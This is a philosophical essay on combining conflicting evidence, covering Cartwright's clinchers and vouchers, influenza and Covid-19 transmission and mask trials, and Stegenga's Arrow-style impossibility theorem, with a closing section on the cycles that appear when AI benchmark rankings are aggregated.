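Stegenga's fourth step draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. In *Are RCTs the gold standard?*, she divides methods for supporting causal claims into two groups. "Clinchers" are deductive, so if the method's assumptions hold and the evidence is as reported, the conclusion must be true. An ideal randomised trial is a clincher, and so are some econometric methods and derivations from established theory. "Vouchers" make a conclusion more credible without guaranteeing it.

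In an ideal trial, where the groups differ only in the treatment, a better result among the treated proves that the treatment worked, but only for the people in the trial, and perhaps only for some of them. Suppose a drug raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in patients with a certain gene and lowers it by 10 points in everyone else. If 70% of a trial's participants carry the gene, the average effect is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, a gain of 4 points. In a hospital where only 30% of patients carry it, the drug would lower average survival by 4 points. This could happen even if the trial were flawless and the biology identical in both places. To apply the result to the hospital, a doctor must assume that the causes work the same way there and that the mix of patients is similar, and the trial provides no evidence for either assumption.

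Advocates of trials distrust observational studies with matched groups because researchers' judgements about which differences matter are fallible. Cartwright notes the irony that these advocates need the same kind of judgement to apply a trial's result to anyone else. How much this matters in practice depends on how often effects reverse. Core GRADE's default assumption is that relative effects seldom differ between groups of patients, which implies that examples like the invented drug are rare. That may well be true for most drugs, but nobody can establish it from the design of the trial being applied.

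Cartwright's example of vouching is the link between low status and poor health. The economist Angus Deaton holds that illness costs people their jobs and income. If so, the link between income and death should weaken among retired people, whose income no longer depends on their health, and among women, who were less attached to the labour force in the period studied. Both predictions held in American mortality data. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot thinks that low status damages health through stress, and has cited twenty years of data on British civil servants, surveys about work, laboratory experiments and studies of primates. Cartwright found this combination of evidence impressive, but complained that "we have no experts on combining disparate kinds of evidence" (quoted in Stegenga's *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, 2014). Cartwright (2011) adds that there are no checklists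 for handling vouching evidence, and suggests that this may be why medical guidelines favour clinchers.

Cartwright also warns that a deductive argument is only as good as its weakest premise. If nine premises are 99% certain, one is 50% certain, and all are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 46%. The warning is sound, but Cartwright gets the mathematics backwards in writing that the conclusion can be no more probable than the premises together. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as the premises together, since it might also be true for other reasons. So if an assumption about the target population is dubious, the trial gives little reason to believe the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be probable.

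Stegenga summarises the distinction as a trade-off, in which clinchers offer high quality and low relevance while vouchers offer the reverse. This is a fair description of many cases but a loose reading of Cartwright, whose distinction concerns the form of the inference. A weak study is not automatically relevant. Deaton's evidence, for example, only vouches for its conclusion, and Cartwright says that it too supports no claim about populations other than the one sampled.

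*A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Stegenga, 2011) separates three questions: whether a finding is credible, whether it bears on the prediction, and what all the evidence together supports. Ranking schemes address the first question. *Evidence-based policy* (Cartwright, 2009) describes the available advice on the second as "thin" and "misleading".

### How influenza spreads

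Stegenga's case study concerns how influenza spreads between people. Specialists traditionally recognised two routes. An "airborne" virus travels on fine particles that can drift a long way, and a "contact" virus travels on larger droplets that soon fall, or survives on surfaces that people touch.

Clinicians tended to believe that influenza spread only by contact. Over years of outbreaks, they had almost never seen the wide scatter of cases they associated with airborne viruses, and nurses and doctors seldom caught influenza from patients they had not cared for closely.

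Some virologists and occupational health experts thought that influenza could be airborne. Animal studies gave mixed results. In the 1960s researchers had prisoner "volunteers" breathe the virus through filters with pores of different sizes, and the results, though open to interpretation, suggested that it could travel through the air. Supporters of this view often cited an aircraft that stood on the ground for several hours with an infected passenger on board. Many other passengers fell ill, and investigators used seating information and laboratory results to map the spread, which they took as a sign of airborne transmission. Mathematical modellers also estimated how many virus particles a sneeze releases, how quickly the droplets shrink, how far they travel and how many are likely to reach another person. With reasonable values, airborne transmission looked fairly probable.

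Much of this evidence is incongruous rather than inconsistent. The aircraft outbreak suggests that influenza can spread through the air of a closed, crowded cabin. The clinicians' experience concerns what usually happens on hospital wards, and both could be right. To apply the aircraft finding to wards, someone has to decide how much ventilation, crowding and hours of exposure matter.

Health departments had to choose masks for hospital staff in a pandemic before the question was settled. If influenza is airborne, staff need filtering masks, which are expensive and cumbersome and must be fitted to each face. If it spreads by contact, cheap surgical masks are enough. In 2007 the UK Department of Health concluded that the "balance of evidence" pointed to large droplets and contact as the main routes, but added that airborne transmission might also occur. Stegenga objects that the department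 never specified what balancing meant. It had no method for combining the models with the clinical experience, and no criterion for deciding which was more relevant to masks. Stegenga concedes that vague appeals to balance may be all that anyone can offer in such a case.

The criticism of the guideline is fair. Two competent teams could have read the same studies, both cited the balance of evidence and recommended different masks, and nobody could have identified the step where their reasoning diverged.

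### The same dispute over Covid-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Eighteen days earlier, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, one of whom had symptoms, had met for a two-and-a-half-hour practice. Investigators later counted 32 confirmed and 20 probable further cases. In *High SARS-CoV-2 Attack Rate Following Exposure at a Choir Practice*, Hamner and colleagues (2020) noted that the singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so the virus could have spread through droplets and contaminated surfaces. They also noted that the singing itself might have released fine aerosols. Miller and colleagues then modelled the air in the hall and concluded that the singers had probably caught the virus by breathing it in. As with the aircraft, the argument was over what the facts were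 evidence for, since the facts themselves were hardly in dispute.

In 2021 Heneghan and colleagues proposed what amounted to a criterion of relevance. They argued in *SARS-CoV-2 and the role of airborne transmission* that no firm conclusion was possible because researchers had not managed to recover and culture live virus from the air. Greenhalgh and colleagues replied in *Ten scientific reasons in support of airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2* that live virus is hard to collect from air, and that nobody had ever cultured measles or tuberculosis from room air, although both diseases are mainly airborne. This was a good reply because, without assuming anything about the new virus, they tested the criterion on two diseases whose route was already known, and it gave the wrong answer.

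The dispute over masks involved more randomised trials. In spring 2020 the DANMASK-19 team randomly assigned 6,024 Danish adults to be advised to wear surgical masks outside the home or to receive no such advice. After a month, 1.8% of the first group and 2.1% of the second had been infected, an odds ratio of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). Few other Danes wore masks at the time, so the trial could test only whether masks protect the wearer.

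*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomised 600 villages in Bangladesh, with more than 340,000 adults. Where the researchers gave out and promoted masks, proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test fell by about 9% (ratio 0.91, interval 0.82 to 1.00). Among people over 60 in the villages that received surgical masks, these infections fell by 35%.

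Jefferson and colleagues (2023) updated a Cochrane review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, which covered 78 randomised trials, many from before the pandemic. Twelve trials compared surgical masks with no masks. For illness resembling influenza or Covid-19, the pooled risk ratio was 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) from nine trials. For laboratory-confirmed infections, it was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) from six trials with 13,919 participants. The reviewers rated both results as moderate certainty and wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably" makes little or no difference.

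The second rating looks generous. If 10% of people without masks became infected, the interval would run from 2.8 fewer infections per 100 people to 4.2 more. Most readers would think this range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, which can justify lowering the rating by two levels under Core GRADE.

Many commentators took the review to show that masks do not work. Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called that reading "inaccurate and misleading". She said the reviewers had asked whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and the results were inconclusive. Jefferson, the lead author, had told an interviewer there was no evidence that masks made any difference. Critics of the review pointed to laboratory measurements of how well masks filter particles.

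The two sides were partly answering different questions. One was whether a mask reduces the wearer's exposure while it is on, and the other was what happens when an authority urges a population to wear masks. Cartwright and Stegenga had already described the same pattern in research on bicycle helmets. Studies that compare injured cyclists with others suggest that helmets prevent head injuries, but studies of places that made helmets compulsory show no clear fall in them, and some suggest a rise. Confounding may explain part of the conflict. But there is also some evidence that drivers give helmeted cyclists less room and that these cyclists take more risks, so a helmet law may change several causes of injury at once.

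Splitting the question helps a good deal, because the Bangladesh trial is fairly direct evidence for a government planning a mask campaign but indirect evidence for a nurse about to enter a patient's room. More directly relevant trials do not always settle the question, however. In 2022 Loeb and colleagues reported a trial in which 1,009 health workers caring for Covid-19 patients wore either surgical masks or fitted N95 respirators. In the surgical mask group 10.5% were infected, against 9.3% in the respirator group, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.69. Respirators could therefore be much better than surgical masks or somewhat worse. Anyone who must choose today will rely partly on the filtration measurements and has to judge how much weight to give them.

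In April 2024, after a long consultation, the WHO published new terminology to replace the categories behind the influenza dispute. It dropped the fixed size cutoff between droplets and aerosols and called them all "infectious respiratory particles". Transmission "through the air" now covers both inhaling these particles and having them land on the mouth, nose or eyes. The consultation did not conclude that every disease people can catch by inhalation requires full airborne precautions, and the WHO left the choice of masks to depend on setting and risk.

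Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, describe this kind of resolution in general terms. They agree with Stegenga that a persistent conflict can turn into a dispute about relevance, but add that researchers may then replace one loose question with several more precise ones, each with its own line of evidence. "Is influenza airborne?" was a loose question, and the move to relevance helped people see what they had been disagreeing about, whereas Stegenga's fifth step makes that move sound like a change of label.

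### Missing or impossible?

Stegenga's fourth step is that scientists lack a universal criterion of relevance. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that nobody could devise one. Nobody had a statistical method for pooling trials in 1850, but statisticians later developed one. In places, Stegenga leaves open whether principled methods for combining discordant evidence exist, and presents the claim that unlike kinds of evidence cannot be combined coherently only as the worst case. (Stegenga later offered an impossibility theorem, which the philosopher Aki Lehtinen disputes.) To show that a universal criterion is impossible, a critic of formal rules needs a further argument, and there are two serious candidates.

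In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of physics John Norton argues that no form of inductive inference is valid everywhere. Facts about each domain determine which inferences people can draw in it. For example, if a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, but if a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, the chemist can't conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form. Only the first is good, because samples of an element such as bismuth generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

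This fits the contrast between the omicron antibodies and hydroxychloroquine, where laboratory results deserved very different weight. A rule that mentions only kinds of study, such as "trials outweigh laboratory work", cannot get both cases right. A more specific rule might, such as one that gives great weight to a laboratory result showing that a necessary step in the treatment has failed. Norton could reply that facts about the treatment would then determine the weight. Defenders of probability models say that one universal form can take such facts as inputs, an argument that needs separate discussion.

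Norton's theory has its own difficulties. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a defence of Norton, reports Thomas Kelly's suggestion that critics look for inductions that seem rational even though the people making them know no relevant local facts. The first weeks of a new disease might offer some, although in January 2020 virologists already knew a fair amount about related coronaviruses. A second difficulty matters more to guideline panels. Skeels explains in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that, on Norton's account, the demand for justification stops at the facts, because a fact, unlike a belief or the use of a rule, is not the sort of thing that needs justifying. That may be right about what makes an inference good, but a panel still needs evidence to find out what the facts are.

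The other argument starts from this need. Suppose a panel has a rule for deciding whether a trial in middle-aged patients applies to patients over 80. To use it, the panel must know whether the two groups respond alike. The evidence for that will come from studies of other patients or another drug, so the panel must ask whether those studies are relevant, and so on. Cartwright and Stegenga make the underlying point that a fact's relevance depends on many other assumptions, some theoretical and some local to the situation.

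Stegenga raises a related problem for methods of combining evidence. Checking whether such a method reaches the truth about a hypothesis requires an independent sign of that truth, but any such sign is itself evidence that the method should have included. A reviewer objected that people can test a method by its predictions. Stegenga replies with the example of a drug judged effective using such a method. Doctors prescribe it, and patients seem to improve. But reports from everyday practice have no control group and are open to wishful thinking, so they are weaker evidence than the trials the method combined and cannot be used to judge the method.

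The answer works for that example, but later evidence is sometimes much better than earlier evidence, as when a large trial like RECOVERY follows a handful of small studies. If researchers keep running such trials on one type of question, they can count how often a given method would have been right. The exchange over cultured virus shows another way to stop the regress, since measles and tuberculosis were settled cases. We may have no independent sign of whether this hypothesis is true but plenty of such signs for others like it, although deciding whether they are enough alike takes a further judgement of relevance.

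The regress is as much a problem for judgement as for rules. An experienced doctor who decides without any rule that a trial applies to a patient of 85 is still assuming that such patients respond like the participants. If that assumption needs evidence when it is written into a rule, it also needs evidence when the doctor relies on it. So the regress is a reason to be modest about any conclusion that goes beyond the people studied, however it is reached, but not a reason to prefer experts to procedures.

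### Two defences of robustness

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, raised the problem of discordance in 2002, before Stegenga's paper, and was more hopeful about resolving it. According to Stegenga, Franklin holds that scientists resolve conflicts with a variety of strategies, most notably by gathering more data with independent techniques. Stegenga welcomes the variety but objects that this main strategy relies on using several techniques, which is what produced the conflict.

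Franklin has the stronger argument in at least one case. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported gravitational waves, detected as tiny vibrations in a large aluminium bar. By 1972 other laboratories were looking for the waves, and many failed to find them. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recount how Weber compared his recordings with those of a detector at another university and found many matching spikes. The recordings were supposed to be simultaneous but turned out to be four hours apart because of a time-zone error, so he had found a signal where there could be none. Critics also calculated that waves as frequent as Weber's would use up the universe's energy implausibly fast. By 1975 many physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong, though nobody had conclusively disproved his findings. In 2015 a far more sensitive instrument, LIGO, detected gravitational waves from two merging black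 holes.

The physicists made progress here without a general criterion of relevance, because they knew a lot about detectors and checked one another's procedures step by step. This counts against Stegenga's third step, because a conflict can also end when somebody finds a mistake. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros distinguish three sources of discordance: isolated slips, random noise, and systematic bias in how researchers collect or process data. Collecting more data of the same kind can remove random noise but not systematic bias.

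Some conflicts remain even after the experiments have been checked for mistakes. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had worked with words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen's team repeated the experiment in 2012 with twice as many participants, infrared timing and experimenters who did not know its purpose, and found no effect. Bargh blamed the changes to the procedure. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros imagine Bargh going further, accepting that Doyen's experiment was correctly run but insisting that it answers a different question. The two sides would then be arguing about relevance, with no mistake left to find, and Franklin's strategies would not settle the argument.

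*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey 2015) offers a different reply to Stegenga, who had called robustness "worse than useless" when evidence conflicts. Hey argues that robustness matters as an aim of inquiry, so a conflict gives researchers a reason to look for its source and to design studies that might reconcile the results. Hey draws partly on trials of moxifloxacin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis. The drug had done well in mice, but early trials in patients disagreed. In one, about 71% of patients had clear cultures after two months, whether they took moxifloxacin or the standard drug it replaced. In another, the figures were 80% with moxifloxacin and 63% with the standard drug. Researchers then examined differences between trial sites, and one study found that cultures took longer to clear in African patients. A reviewer who had averaged the trials, or dropped the less convenient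 ones, might not have looked for such differences.

This is good advice for people who plan research, because they can respond to a conflict by running another study. It helps a panel that must issue guidance next month less. Stegenga's complaint was that robustness doesn't settle what to conclude while the evidence still conflicts, and Hey's point is compatible with that.

### Universal and local standards

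Stegenga says that scientists lack a "metastandard", meaning a rule for comparing and combining the results of different methods. Such a rule could be universal, covering any kinds of evidence on any hypothesis, or local, agreed in advance for a single kind of question. For example, a panel reviewing antibody treatments might agree to stop counting trials against older variants as evidence of benefit if an antibody no longer neutralises a new variant at the concentrations found in patients' blood. Two competent teams with the same laboratory results would then usually reach the same verdict on the antibody, but the rule would not help them assess hydroxychloroquine or masks.

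Some arguments against formal standards rule out more than others. Stegenga's survey of the influenza evidence shows that policymakers choosing masks in 2007 had neither kind of standard. But it gives no reason to think they could not have agreed on a local one, perhaps by stating beforehand which patterns of spread would count as airborne.

Cartwright's argument rules out any standard, even a local one, that uses only features of a trial to decide whether it applies to new patients. Traditional hierarchies cannot judge relevance because they consider only those features. The argument does not rule out standards that also use facts about the new patients, such as the concentration of a drug in their blood.

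If Norton is right, there can be no universal standard, but we should expect local ones, because a domain with well-understood facts can support firm rules of inference. The antibody rule, for example, is reasonable because virologists know how the antibodies work.

The regress applies to both kinds of rule in principle, because every rule rests on some assumption that it does not itself establish. In practice it threatens local rules much less, at least where similar cases have been settled. A panel could check whether, for earlier variants, loss of neutralisation in the laboratory was followed by loss of benefit in patients. Nobody could run a comparable check on a rule meant to cover every hypothesis in science.

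The relevance problem leaves room for a good deal of formal weighing, if people do it for one kind of question at a time and have some settled cases to learn from. But someone must first judge what kind of question a new case raises. In early 2020, health agencies already had detailed precautions for droplet diseases and for airborne ones, and they still had to judge which set suited a new virus.

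## Is there a proof that no rule can combine conflicting evidence?

Stegenga's argument about relevance left open whether there could be a general rule for combining conflicting evidence. Two years later, *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (Stegenga, 2011) proved that no rule of a certain kind can meet four reasonable-looking conditions. The proof adapts a famous result about voting. Critics accept the logic but doubt both that all the conditions are reasonable and that anyone has to use a rule of that kind.

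### Arrow's theorem

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol must choose between building a school, a hospital and a cinema. Ann ranks them in that order. Bob puts the hospital first, then the cinema, then the school. Carol puts the cinema first, then the school, then the hospital. If they vote on each pair, the school beats the hospital, the hospital beats the cinema, and the cinema beats the school, each by two votes to one. Each person has a sensible ranking, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

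Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better voting rule could avoid such trouble. He defined a rule as any method that turns every voter's ranking into one ranking for the group. He listed a few modest demands, such as that no single voter should always get their way, and proved that no rule can meet all of them if there are at least two voters and at least three options.

### Methods in place of voters

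Stegenga replaces the voters with methods and the options with hypotheses. In the influenza dispute, for example, the hypotheses might be that the virus spreads by direct contact, on large droplets, or on fine airborne particles. The results of each method support some of these more than others, which gives one ranking per method. A rule for combining evidence turns those rankings into an overall ranking. Stegenga asks it to meet four conditions:

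- Unanimity: if the evidence from every method supports one hypothesis more than another, the rule ranks them that way too.
- Non-dictatorship: no single method always settles the overall ranking, whatever the others show.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two hypotheses depends only on how each method ranks those two against each other.
- Ordered output: for every possible combination of rankings, the rule gives back a proper ranking, which may contain ties but no cycles.

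With at least two methods and three hypotheses, no rule can meet all four. An invented set of rankings with the same pattern as the votes above helps show why.

| Method | Best supported | Second | Least supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak patterns | Contact | Droplets | Airborne |
| Animal experiments | Droplets | Airborne | Contact |
| Mathematical models | Airborne | Contact | Droplets |

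If the rule follows the majority on each pair, it ranks contact above droplets, droplets above airborne, and airborne above contact. That is a cycle, so majority rule fails the condition of ordered output.

Any other rule must break the cycle, and unless it declares a three-way tie, it must put at least one pair of hypotheses in an order that only one method supports. Suppose it ranks contact above airborne, an order that only the outbreak patterns support. By independence, it must do the same whenever the methods split this way over the two, whatever they show about droplets.

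Now suppose instead that the outbreak patterns rank contact first, airborne second and droplets third, while the animal experiments and the models both put airborne first. The rule still puts contact above airborne, because the methods split over that pair as before. It puts airborne above droplets, because all three methods do. To avoid a cycle, it must therefore put contact above droplets. This holds however the animal experiments and the models rank contact against droplets, so the rule follows the outbreak patterns on that pair even if both other methods put droplets higher. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so the rule always follows the outbreak patterns and is therefore a dictatorship.

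Declaring a three-way tie doesn't help, because independence would then require the rule to tie any two of these routes whenever the methods split over them in the same way. Suppose the animal experiments now favour droplets, then contact, then airborne, and the models favour contact, then airborne, then droplets, while the outbreak patterns stay as in the table. The splits between contact and droplets and between droplets and airborne are unchanged, so the rule must still tie both pairs. Contact would then tie with airborne, although all three methods rank contact higher, which violates unanimity.

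### Are the four conditions reasonable?

Stegenga admits that even unanimity has exceptions. In his example, Dr Blue tells a hospital's chief of medicine that a patient is getting drug X, which is known to help. Dr Green reports giving the same patient drug Y, also known to help. Either report alone should make the chief more confident that the patient will survive. But the chief knows that the two drugs together destroy the kidneys, so both reports together should make the chief less confident. Stegenga suggests in a footnote that the chief's knowledge of the interaction could count as evidence from a third method, in which case unanimity would still hold.

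Non-dictatorship is the condition that matters most for evidence hierarchies. A hierarchy in which trials always prevail over cohort studies, and cohort studies over laboratory work, is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, even if the lower levels break the tie when the trials are evenly balanced. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, calls this arrangement a "serial" dictatorship and notes that it satisfies the other conditions. So the theorem can also be read as a partial defence of strict hierarchies. If people have only rankings and insist on the other three conditions, the only rules available to them are dictatorships of some kind.

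Stegenga considers non-dictatorship a requirement of rationality, because people should take all the relevant evidence into account. That seems too quick, since a serial dictatorship does consult the lower levels, though only to break ties. Okasha has a better objection, made about a strict empiricist who always prefers whichever theory fits the data best. Real data contain errors, so a slightly better fit may mean nothing. Likewise, under a strict hierarchy a trial of forty patients that leaned slightly one way would overrule a careful cohort study of a hundred thousand. (GRADE is not a dictatorship of trials, as the decision on omicron antibodies showed.)

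Independence is the most disputed condition. It forbids, for example, the Borda count, which gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them. Suppose there are two methods, and each gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. The outbreak patterns rank contact first, then droplets, then airborne spread, and the animal experiments rank droplets first, then contact, then airborne spread. Contact and droplets tie with five points each. If the animal experiments instead put contact last, droplets win by five points to four, although each method still ranks contact and droplets in the same order as before. Independence forbids this change in the result, but the change isn't obviously a mistake, since a hypothesis that comes last has arguably done worse than one that comes second. Stegenga notes that Kiribati has used the Borda count in elections, and accepts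 that independence is desirable rather than strictly necessary.

Stegenga also considers an apparent exception. Ecologists know that diverse ecosystems tend to be productive, but not which causes which. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.6 to one mechanism by which diversity raises productivity, and 0.4 to one by which productivity raises diversity. Somebody then thinks of a second mechanism by which diversity raises productivity, just as plausible as the first. The two split the 0.6, so the original mechanism drops to 0.3, below the 0.4 for the opposite direction, without any new evidence. Stegenga replies that the ecologists should have reserved some probability for mechanisms nobody had thought of yet.

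Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, points out that this differs from Arrow's condition. The ecologists added a hypothesis, whereas Arrow's condition concerns changes in how a fixed list of hypotheses is ranked. Stegenga's proof uses the correct version, so the theorem stands, but the examples meant to make independence attractive don't support that version. Lehtinen adds that many voting theorists now reject the condition, partly because a rule applied to each pair separately cannot use the fact that each ranking is free of cycles.

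### Rankings and degrees of support

The theorem covers only rules that take in rankings. It doesn't apply to a rule that also takes in how strongly each method supports each hypothesis, on scales comparable between methods. Stegenga acknowledges this, and argues that rankings are often all we have.

The usual measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depend on a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Anyone can calculate it when, for instance, the hypothesis concerns the colours of balls in an urn and the evidence is a random draw. Stegenga argues that in most empirical science, people first have to weigh the quality of the evidence, its relevance, the size of the effect and the agreement with other findings. They can do this in several equally rational ways that lead to different likelihoods, so no single likelihood is correct. But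 scientists can often tell that the evidence supports one hypothesis more than another.

One weakness of this argument is that rational people who weigh quality and relevance differently may also disagree about the order of the hypotheses. Stegenga answers that a number requires more justification than an order. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that an order can be justified whenever a number can't.

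The other weak point is that evidence can be described more precisely than by a ranking, even without exact numbers. RECOVERY counts very heavily against the claim that hydroxychloroquine prevents most deaths, while the small animal studies count only slightly against it. Few people could put defensible numbers on that difference, but it is much more informative than a ranking. Stegenga concedes in a footnote that the case for using only rankings would need a further argument if such information exists. He says he knows of no general way to obtain it, but it seems to me fairly common.

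Lehtinen objects to discarding this kind of information and illustrates the point with invented scores for three hypotheses. Each column shows the scores from one method.

| Hypothesis | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| z | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

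If we keep only the rankings, the three methods form a cycle. With the scores, and no reason to trust one method more than another, y comes out ahead, because it does very well on two methods. If we then learn that method 3 is extremely reliable and the other two are not, z wins easily. (Lehtinen prints 0.1 for y in the last column, evidently a slip, but the order is the same either way.)

Lehtinen needs both the scores and the weights, because weights alone would not break the cycle unless one method outweighed the other two combined. With weights of 4, 3 and 3, for example, any two methods together outweigh the third, so the majority result is still cyclic.

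Lehtinen's most interesting argument is that nobody can combine evidence without comparing methods. Someone who includes trials and animal studies but leaves out newspaper anecdotes has already given the anecdotes a weight of zero and the others a weight above zero. This is a good reply to anyone who says that people can choose the inputs but know nothing about how the methods compare. But, as Lehtinen accepts, it doesn't supply the weights that the table uses, because knowing that two methods both deserve some weight leaves almost any ratio between them possible.

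In practice, a reviewer with a handful of methods can also go back and look at what each one found, while an election must produce a winner from votes that people cast once. Cycles may be uncommon anyway. Three methods can rank three hypotheses without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Lehtinen thinks the real difficulties are that methods give results in different forms and may not measure the same thing. These difficulties are part of the relevance problem and arise whether or not there is a cycle.

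Lehtinen rejects the theorem but recommends no better formula, and agrees with Stegenga that combining evidence should not usually be mechanical. In Lehtinen's view, reviewers who know nothing about how the methods compare should try to find out rather than combine the evidence. Reviewers who do know something should use that knowledge, examining the evidence and how researchers produced it before deciding whether to combine any of it.

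### Okasha, Morreau and Stegenga on choosing theories

A similar debate concerns how scientists choose between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that they look for accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable algorithms for trading these off, not just one. Okasha treated each criterion as a voter and concluded from Arrow's theorem that there might be no acceptable algorithm at all.

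Okasha's preferred way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that voting rules can escape the theorem if they use richer information than rankings. Knowing how strongly each person feels helps only if those feelings can be compared between people. Okasha argued that some scientific methods already use information this rich. For example, a Bayesian ranks theories by multiplying each theory's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence under that theory. Probabilities share a common scale, so the theorem does not apply.

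Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, agreed that it would be irrational to ignore such information, but argued that scientists rarely have it. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters. But in the 1940s biologists were debating whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. If one criterion yields numbers and another only a ranking, Stegenga suggested converting the numbers to a ranking so that the two are comparable.

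Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replied that two criteria need not share a scale. Suppose one model has 25% more parameters than another but 40% less error. Those percentages are comparable whatever units we use, and a theorem by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark shows that such comparisons are enough to escape Arrow's result. This answers Stegenga's technical point, but somebody still has to decide how much reduction in error justifies an extra parameter. Okasha and Stegenga hardly disagree about how often scientists have rich information, since Okasha had said from the start that this way out works only in some cases.

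Michael Morreau challenged a different assumption, that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Experiments cannot change which of two theories is simpler, so the rule does not need to handle the reverse order. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) illustrated this with a toy model in which seven theories are ranked by simplicity and by fit to the data. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria allow more than two billion combinations of rankings. At most 511 of these could arise in the model, one for each possible body of data.

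Okasha accepted the criticism but argued that an impossibility result might still apply, because versions of Arrow's theorem hold for much smaller sets of combinations of rankings. Weymark has since worked out one case, with two criteria that never produce ties, one of which has a fixed ranking. An acceptable rule exists in that case, but among any three theories, a single criterion alone settles the order of at least one pair. Morreau had also proved that a related theorem holds in some versions of the toy model. Okasha's final view is that scientists probably escape the theorem in several ways: they often compare only two theories, they sometimes have more information than rankings, and some combinations of rankings cannot occur.

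Morreau's argument does not carry over easily to Stegenga's theorem about evidence, because the simplicity of a theory is fixed, while a trial could have come out in many ways. *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice* (2020) offers a different reason for limiting the combinations. Evidence tests a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, a point associated with the physicist Pierre Duhem. The aircraft outbreak supports airborne influenza only if we assume something about the air in the cabin. So evidence ranks packages of hypotheses and assumptions, and the paper argues that in typical cases this restricts the possible rankings enough to avoid Arrow's result. The idea is appealing because the assumptions that make evidence hard to compare would also make it possible to combine, but a panel would still have to agree on those assumptions.

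### The theorem applied to AI benchmarks

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and often want to combine several measures into a single ranking. In 2024 Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's theorem to study benchmarks with many tasks, and highlighted a trade-off between the diversity of the tasks and the stability of the ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. It uses HELM MMLU, a set of published results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. The results for formal logic contain a cycle.

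| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length of output in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

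That figure makes cycles sound more common than they are, because the researchers searched every trio of models and every trio from six measures, and counted a subject if they found even one cycle. In a broader test, they used 3,486 settings, each combining one of 83 sets of models with one of 42 sets of measures. Across all the subjects in these settings, majority voting produced a proper ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with about 67% for random rankings.

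Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates Arrow's independence condition. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average position on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found an addition that reversed the order of two models already on the list. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from ahead of GPT-3.5 to behind it. Although this reversal involves a new candidate, it is a true violation of Arrow's condition, because the order of the other two models depends on where Llama 2 ranks. If Llama 2 had come last on every measure, the old order would have survived.

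The researchers then looked for patterns that rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if we can place all the models along one line so that scores on each measure peak at one point and fall with distance from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then gives a proper ranking, provided the number of voters is odd. In 1,426 of the 3,486 settings (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Breaking ties between models at random lowers the share to about 30%.

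Most of this structure comes from measures that nearly duplicate one another. When all the measures were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the answer, all the rankings were single-peaked in 411 of 415 settings. When speed or length was included, this was true in 1,015 of 3,071 settings. With one measure of accuracy plus both speed and length, majority voting still gave a proper ranking about 81% of the time.

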